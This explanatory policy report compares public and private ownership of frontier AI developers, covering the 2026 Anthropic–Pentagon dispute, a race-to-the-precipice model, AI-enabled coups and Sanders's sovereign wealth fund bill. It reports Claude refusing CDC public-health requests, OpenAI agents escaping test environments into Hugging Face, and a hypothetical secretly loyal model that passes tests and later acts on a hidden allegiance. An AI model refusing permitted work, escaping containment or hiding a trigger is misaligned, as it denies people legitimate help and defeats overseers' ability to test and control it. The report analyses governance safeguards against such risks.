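China's government also has more forceful ways to direct AI developers. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Under a 2024 technical standard, a chatbot should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse.

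The same 2023 rules require companies to prevent children from becoming dependent on AI services. State control can therefore reduce commercial harms, such as those from Meta's flirtatious chatbots, while increasing censorship. The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, so they restrict what the public can read more than what a laboratory can build.

The Chinese state sometimes takes a tiny stake in a company that comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of its three board seats. By comparison, Microsoft has a far larger share of OpenAI but no right to appoint a director. The Chinese government can also influence which chips developers use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop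 buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

Chinese entrepreneurs know that falling out with the government can damage their business. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators. Within days they had halted the stock listing of his payments company, Ant, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. Beraja and colleagues cite Ma as evidence that even China's most successful entrepreneurs cannot rely on their legal rights. A developer without that protection would find it very hard to refuse a request from the police, whatever the developer's legal form.

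### The two uses that Anthropic refused

An American developer refused its government. The facts of the dispute come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later made a version for them, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public one. Anthropic let the agencies use it for analysing foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a human making the decision.

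In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate. For example, American agencies have bought people's location data from brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of such records far faster than human analysts.

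The department wanted general permission and did not ask for either use specifically. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

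Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

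### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The judges reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the government by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
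| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was Claude a security risk? | The government had no real basis to expect sabotage | The department had "ample support" for its view |
| Was the process fair? | No, because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, because it had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

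The district judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally applied the label, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She struck down the label under the older law and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's instruction to contractors.

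The appeals court considered only the 2018 law. The majority pointed to occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

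The two courts differed on how much control Anthropic kept. Lin found that once the company had delivered a model to the department's systems, it could not change the model, shut it down or see what officials asked it. Its two restrictions existed only in the contract. The best-known refusals had involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. But the appeals court's concern had some basis, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request even when nobody at the company can interfere. The department could reduce that risk by testing each model before using it, as it already did.

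On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent (2026) reports in DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request. It was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

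The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. This took longer than planned because Claude was part of many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Musk's AI company have taken on more of the work.

### A safeguard or a veto?

For people who worry about governments misusing AI, the dispute is a reason to oppose state ownership of developers. If the department had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have ordered its managers to remove the restrictions. There would have been no contract to negotiate, and probably no lawsuit to make the disagreement public. Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers and a right to go to court.

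The opposing view is that a company's executives should not decide how an elected government defends the country. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. Critics of the military also would not welcome every refusal by a private owner. In 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Hart and colleagues had a similar problem in mind when they argued against private armies.

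The strength of this objection depends on what Anthropic asked for. If a company refuses to sell its product for a certain purpose, the government can still buy another one, but a say in live operations would be much closer to a veto. The under secretary, Emil Michael, testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that officials could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. If his account is accurate, the department had good reason to dislike the idea. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules.

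Both sides accept that the department can choose another supplier. Any further penalty for refusing matters more to the question of ownership, because some companies will refuse if they lose only the contract, but very few will if they also lose every customer that does business with the military. Anthropic told the court that the label had cost it billions of dollars in business, but it was rich enough to fight the government and still list on the stock market in November. A start-up with one large government customer probably could not do the same.

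A company's refusal has a limited effect when other companies will do the work. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir. Eight years later, Google is one of the companies replacing Anthropic. A private owner that refuses can delay a government and draw attention to what it wants, but only a law can bind every supplier. Such a law would also bind a state laboratory.

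### Spying and targeting

Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April 2026, while the label was in force, news organisations reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The NSA's targets reportedly included Chinese networks. Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. That interest also shows how much an intelligence agency values a capability that a commercial developer considers too dangerous to sell widely.

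Spying on a foreign military is not necessarily misuse, and Anthropic's rules allowed it. But outsiders cannot easily check what the NSA does with a model, and neither can Anthropic if the NSA runs the model on its own systems.

The American military also uses AI in combat. 정 reports that Claude sorted and analysed information in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform that Palantir runs. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions. Neither report explains what the AI contributed to any particular strike.

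In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army developed itself. He based his report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender rated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would be about 3,700 people if that rate applied to the whole list.

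The army disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says analysts examine each target independently. The six officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their figures. But their explanation for the short reviews, constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets, is plausible. That pressure resembles a company's pressure to release products quickly, although nobody was trying to make money.

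A supplier that runs the computers can sometimes limit this kind of use. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The army had built Lavender itself, so no outside company could have cut it off.

### Would a civilian agency behave differently?

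Police forces, armies and spy agencies exist partly to watch people or use force, and they do much of their work in secret. Health ministries and public research laboratories have different aims. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's requests for help with public health, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

No democratic civilian agency runs a frontier model, so no direct record exists. The study of China is a poor substitute because it covers an authoritarian government and a much narrower technology. In a democracy, a city that bought facial recognition after every protest would face journalists, judges and voters, though they might not stop it. Beraja and colleagues also note that state demand can produce technology that benefits everyone, as when American military research led to the internet.

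The Anthropic dispute offers one piece of discouraging evidence about civilian agencies. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs had ended or suspended their use of Claude, although they had no part in the argument about weapons. The Securities and Exchange Commission had done the same, although Congress designed it to be fairly independent of the president. The day after the order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another independent body, turned down a request to use Claude. Lin later ruled that the order was unlawful retaliation.

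A social media post was enough for officials to drop a chatbot they had chosen, before any court had considered whether the order was legal. Many of them might refuse a much more serious request, such as spying on the president's critics. Even so, a civilian AI laboratory under the same president would need stronger legal protection than these agencies had if it were to refuse an improper request.

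## Would a single state project end the race or make abuse of power easier?

A single American state project would end the race among American developers but not the race with China, which it might make worse. It would probably protect models better against ordinary thieves. It would also make abuse of power easier, because nobody else in the country would have comparable AI with which to resist whoever ran the project. Several countries could share control to reduce that danger, though no government has tried this with frontier AI.

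### Why racers skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. A team could be a company, a charity or a government.

Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

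A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a safe AI, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e if the AI works, which happens with probability s, so the team expects to gain εse/µ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

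se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

With n teams, every team takes full precautions if µ/(en) is more than 1. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, so the risk is 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to the case where µ is 1.

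| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how capable they are, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one that is 0.6 ahead has a 40 percent chance.

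Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by skipping precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

### What a new owner would change in the race

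The model has no term for profit. The payoff of 1 could stand for revenue, national security or a cure for cancer, and a charity takes the same risks as a company with the same enmity. Changing the owner therefore affects the risk only if it also changes the number of teams, their enmity, what they know about one another, or how much time they save by skipping precautions.

Merging the American developers would reduce the number of teams, but it could raise enmity. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Four companies with an enmity of 0.5 produce the same 50 percent risk as two governments with an enmity of 1. A company that loses the race loses customers, and it may own part of the winner, as Google owns part of Anthropic. A government that loses to a hostile state may fear for its country's independence.

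In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue against nationalisation. He helped to write the race model, but would rather reduce enmity between teams than the number of teams. He proposes that AI companies let people and governments around the world buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country, so that a rival government would still gain something if it lost the race. He notes that an American state project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership. But he concedes that the chance to buy shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects.

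The model is too simple to give real probabilities. It assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, so a team with no rivals would cause no disasters. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI is safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that the company had meant to keep offline, and a state project would have to solve the same technical problem. Having no rivals would give it more time, but that would help only if it used the time well.

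### The companies' wish to slow down

Armstrong and colleagues note that teams can also reduce the risk by agreeing to be careful together. In September 2026 the leaders of the main American developers appeared to want such an agreement. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Dario Amodei published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to slow its progress together and put more effort into safety, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, responded in agreement the same day.

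Six days later, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them under antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit supply. The four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between profit-seeking companies.

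Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

A few supportive posts on social media may not amount to an illegal agreement. But for a slowdown to be useful, the companies would need to settle much more detail, such as how large a training run each could start and how the others could check. The more precise they were, the more their talks would resemble a deal that antitrust law forbids.

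The episode weakens the claim that profit-seeking owners will always race unless someone stops them, since these leaders said they would prefer to slow down together. But their motives may be mixed, because if every company spends less on new models, they all save money and none loses customers to a faster rival. The subscribers reasonably argue that the companies shouldn't be the only judges of how much slowing down is good for everyone else.

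A common owner would remove the antitrust obstacle to a joint pause. American courts do not treat a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as competitors who can conspire, and federal antitrust law does not apply to the federal government itself. If OpenAI and Anthropic were two divisions of a state laboratory, its director could order both to wait. A private merger would be harder because it would have to pass antitrust review. Bostrom's version with a single AI company would need the government to waive antitrust enforcement.

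But nationalising several of the world's most valuable companies would be a drastic way to let their leaders talk to each other, when the government could instead grant the waiver or impose a slowdown on everyone. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A company can also stop on its own. A week after the lawsuit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

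### The case for merging the developers

Besides slowing down, a public project could absorb its rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The partnership would train frontier models at heavily guarded sites in the United States, starting with a pilot. If the pilot went well, it would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and might eventually become the only buyer of the most advanced AI chips.

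Belfield argues that a partnership including the main chip-producing countries would have a clear lead, so it could spend longer on testing than companies under pressure from competitors and shareholders. The reasoning is the same as in the race model, where a bigger lead allows more safety.

Other supporters of a joint project take CERN as their model. European countries funded the laboratory together because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone, and frontier AI is becoming similarly expensive. But particle physics has little direct military use, so rival states could work on it together. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable.

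He prefers to compare his partnership with the F-35 fighter programme. American allies helped pay for the F-35 in return for contracts and access, a private company led the work, and the United States kept first use. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Belfield also ranked three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private companies | One country's project | Allied partnership |
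|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe from accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, but that researcher supports public involvement and still puts a purely national project below private companies on racing, conflict and misuse by the owner. The allied partnership ranks best on all three because it would have to justify its actions to several governments. But Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions. Its allies would probably have a right to be consulted and could leave, though leaving would be a weak threat once the best models were already running in the United States.

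A single state project would at least make it clear who was responsible. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, according to The Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised their decisions, and it was unclear who had the authority to restrict the model. With a state project, voters and legislators would know whom to blame, but they would also need to know what the project was doing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was so secret that Harry Truman, President Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

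### Would one project be harder to rob?

Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND for security against the theft of a model's files. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. Only the top levels would protect a model from a determined foreign state.

A government could insist on those levels of security. It could investigate employees' finances and foreign relatives, make them work in windowless rooms and ban their phones. Companies are unlikely to do this unless their competitors have to as well, because it would slow research and drive away staff. A state project would also lose some researchers over these measures.

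Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle AGI, examines this question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help for security. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder, and perhaps sooner, to steal from it. Forethought concludes that merging projects would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China. A government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

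The Manhattan Project shows that concentrating secrets in one place does not always protect them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship, passed its research to the Soviet Union. Belfield notes that Fuchs was one of several spies, some of them American.

### How China might respond

Merging American AI companies into a single state project would still leave at least two competitors in the race. Forethought expects that combining the companies' computing power could speed up American research and extend the United States' lead, which could allow it to pause at a dangerous moment. But a large state project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and lose the new ideas that come from competition. China might respond by merging its own developers, or by trying to cut off the supply of advanced chips, for example with a blockade of Taiwan.

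Pausing could also be politically harder. A president who had persuaded Congress to pay for the project as a way to beat China would find it awkward to stop work while ahead.

Beijing might not do the same. The Chinese government can already steer its developers, so it could give them more money and chips, and put more pressure on them, without owning them. The Cairo Review argues that when American companies present safety and a lead over China as a single goal, Beijing has reason to see the companies as part of a national-security project. An American state project would confirm that suspicion.

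In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, warn of a more dangerous response. They think a state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power from AI would try to stop it, first with spying and cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this view, an American crash programme would be a mistake because it assumes that China would not interfere.

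This threat might slow the race, since neither side could expect a rush for dominance to succeed. But Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the standoff would be stable. Each state would need to see the other's progress and be able to disrupt it, so security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals out but weak enough to let foreign governments in. That conflicts with the promise of an impenetrable state project. Seeing each other's progress could also encourage risk-taking, since teams in the race model usually take more risks when they know more about one another, although that model does not include sabotage.

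A private developer could also become a target if it came close enough to overwhelming power. Merging developers into a single state project would raise that danger mainly by making the project's purpose look more military and by putting more of the country's AI in one place.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superhuman AI soon. They rate an American national project as low in misuse by terrorists and other malicious outsiders, but high in the risk of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control of the AI. They rate today's private development as high in both misuse and loss of control, and medium in the other two. In their view, a merger would therefore reduce misuse but make war and authoritarian rule more likely, and the risk of losing control would remain high. They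 would prefer countries to prepare for a coordinated halt.

Forethought is also sceptical of merging, but for a different reason. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, and worries more about who would control an AI that worked. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely should give more weight to slowing the race, even if that concentrates power somewhat. But to favour a merger, they would also need to believe it would slow China too.

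### A leader who no longer needs helpers

Seizing a country has always required the help of soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the government running, and any of them can refuse, resign or warn the public. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who also work with Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators, a leader can use machines trained to obey in place of people who might refuse. A handful of people, or even one person, could then carry out a coup, even in an established democracy.

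A head of state has the best opportunity to do this openly, because heads of state already command armies and officials. Suppose a president replaces a large part of the army with autonomous drones that follow the president's orders above all others. If the president then loses an election and refuses to leave, the drones could fire on protesters without any soldier having to agree.

The head of an AI company has less formal authority but better access to the technology. They could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and sell it to the army. The model might behave perfectly in tests and act on that loyalty only when they needed it to. Later models could inherit the loyalty if the company used the first one to build them.

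Either kind of leader could also keep the strongest model for private use. A small group with exclusive access to a model with superhuman skill in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design could build up power long before it tried anything that looked like a coup. This would be misuse by the owner, whatever the owner's legal form.

The argument depends on AI that can replace people across an army or a government, which no state has yet. People may also restrain their leaders less well now than the argument implies. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back their chief executive, and several American agencies dropped Claude within days of an order that a judge later found unlawful. Still, those employees and officials could have refused, and a leader with obedient AI would not need their cooperation.

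A single state project would give the president, who already commands the army, control of the best AI. Forethought thinks the danger would also grow because a project without competitors would be under no pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. Fewer outside experts would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty in its models, or a reason to expose one. Rival companies today have both, and they sometimes compete to look safer by publishing research or examining one another's models.

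Private ownership could lead to the same result, because a company that pulled far enough ahead would have the same advantages with less public oversight. Forethought believes rules could prevent this, for example by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Those rules would need a government independent of the company, which state ownership would rule out.

### Safeguards against a seizure of power

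Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, whoever gives the order. They also want independent experts to examine models for hidden loyalties, and developers to monitor how their own senior staff use the most dangerous capabilities. Under their proposals, developers would share those capabilities with several groups, including the bodies that oversee them, so that no small group has capabilities that nobody else can match.

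For governments, they recommend clear rules on official uses of AI, closer oversight of developers, and military systems that obey the law before they obey any individual. Requiring military systems to obey the law would not give a supplier a veto over lawful military decisions, which is what the Department of War objected to in Anthropic's terms. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that if one supplier had planted a secret loyalty, the others' systems would not share it.

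A state project could adopt most of these measures, but the last one would be impossible if the project had absorbed every domestic supplier. The others would depend more on the project policing itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes specialised auditors, a team that measures risk separately from the people managing it, and plans for emergencies that include an attempted power grab from within. These would help against a rogue manager, but if the culprit were the person at the top, they might be able to dismiss the auditors.

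Forethought notes that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project could drop them more easily than a company could ignore its rivals. It concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, but is very uncertain. It thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. As a compromise, a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt the models and compete to sell them.

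### Sharing control among several countries

Foreign governments might restrain an American president better than auditors who work for the president. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a design based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI and would ban training frontier AI outside the project.

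The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could make everyday decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any decision, but it would need at least five of the other eight founders to approve a major one.

Physical controls would back up the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that no country could run it alone. The United States could otherwise ignore the votes once it had the finished AGI. If a president tried to use the AI for a coup, foreign leaders could switch it off.

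Involving more countries in the design means more spies and slower decisions, and a shutdown switch is a target for blackmail or attack. The larger question is why Washington would agree to this design while American companies are ahead. According to the proposal, the allies could share the cost, and some of them control equipment needed to make advanced chips. They could threaten to withhold it, although several of them also rely on the United States for their defence.

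China would be welcome to join the project but would not be a founder. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to its AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In terms of the race model, the offer is meant to reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. If the Chinese government distrusted the promise, it would probably keep racing.

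A much smaller step would be to pause development and leave the companies in private hands. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan for the United States to pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed an agreed threshold, and to call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft a treaty, and according to the plan's own summary, enforcement might not work.

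Intelsat succeeded, but its public ownership did not last. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Intelsat faced growing competition from other satellites and then from fibre-optic cables, while the Cold War rivalry that had first motivated the United States faded. Its members privatised it in 2001. An international AI project could also be privatised, and its owners would then control whatever it had built.

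## What would the public-ownership proposals of 2026 change?

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the American government half of every large AI company and effective control of many of them. OpenAI's offer of up to 5 percent of its shares would give the public some money but probably no say in the company's decisions. A third plan would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories, but only if they failed as businesses. Sanders's bill and the national laboratory plan could reduce commercial harm, but they would also make it easier for the government, as owner, to misuse AI if their safeguards failed. None of the three proposals would do much to reduce the pressure to race, and none had become law or a signed deal by early December 2026.

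| Proposal | Who would receive the money | Who would decide | Route most likely to weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A federal fund would get half | A federal commission, alongside existing owners | Commercial harm |
| OpenAI's donation | A public fund would get up to 5 percent | The same people as now | None directly |
| National laboratories | Nobody, as fees would go towards costs | Congress and public managers | Commercial harm |
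| Existing public laboratories | Nobody | Universities and research agencies | None at their present size |

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would require AI companies to pay a one-time tax in newly created shares instead of cash. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, so someone who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

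The government would keep its half permanently. Whenever a developer issued more shares, to investors or to its own staff, it would have to issue the same number to the government. A developer that sold 10 million shares to investors would have to create 20 million and would receive money for only half of them. This would make new computing centres more expensive to finance, which might slow American developers but would not affect Chinese ones.

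The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. This would include chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as AI developers. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, puts the fund's value at $7 trillion, so the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI, valued most recently at $1.25 trillion, would supply less than a tenth of the fund. A laboratory that developed a powerful model in secret and sold nothing would owe no shares, even though its owner might need the most oversight.

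Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Google would have to split its AI work from its search engine, and Meta its chatbots from Facebook. The split could do more to reduce commercial harm than the shares would. A separate chatbot company would have no reason to keep people on Facebook, though it would need its own income and might find other ways to hold users' attention. Ninety days is a very short time to break up some of the world's largest companies.

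### Who would cast the votes?

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to the same party, but a party that held the White House and both chambers could still choose a majority.

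Sanders's office describes the commission as a way to "block decisions that hurt the American people", but in an ordinary company it could also choose directors. It would hold exactly half of the votes, which is usually a majority of those cast because some private shareholders never vote. At most companies, a shareholder with a majority of the votes cast can elect the entire board. The bill would require the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allowed.

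The government would receive half of every class of stock, which would have stranger results at companies with unusual structures. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors through a special class of stock, and the commission would get half of that class. If the commission and the Foundation disagreed, neither could elect anyone, and the sitting directors would normally stay in office. The bill would also bar AI companies from sharing directors with organisations that are not AI companies. Read literally, this would end the overlap between the boards of OpenAI and its Foundation.

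The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so at the shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. A director who wanted to delay a dangerous model would have much better legal protection than a director of an ordinary company. But the bill does not rank the five goals. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders expects the commission to work against decisions that could cause widespread job losses. The directors might spend more effort on protecting jobs than on stopping hackers or testing chatbots for flattery.

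American Action Forum mainly objects that the government would use its board seats to pursue political agendas and reward its friends. Companies that wanted to sell to an AI developer might come to care more about their relationship with the White House than about their products. Existing AI companies could also use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors.

The bill has some safeguards against this. The commission would publish its votes at least every three months, and its members could not own shares in AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This limit may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

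Sanders would add that private owners already make these decisions and are accountable to nobody. He is right about the founders' power, but his bill would also let the government influence companies out of public view. If the government had held half the seats on Anthropic's board, it might have got its way over military use of Claude in private, without blacklisting the company. The bill would require the commission to publish its shareholder votes, but companies could keep much of what happened in the boardroom confidential.

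### What would a safety delay cost the treasury?

Each year, Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. The table shows the amounts for OpenAI alone and for the whole fund, ignoring running costs and assuming a population of 342 million. It also shows the cost of a three-month safety delay, on the pessimistic assumption that a company would pay out nothing during those months.

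| | OpenAI alone | All the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | $1.25 trillion | $14 trillion |
| Government's half | $625 billion | $7 trillion |
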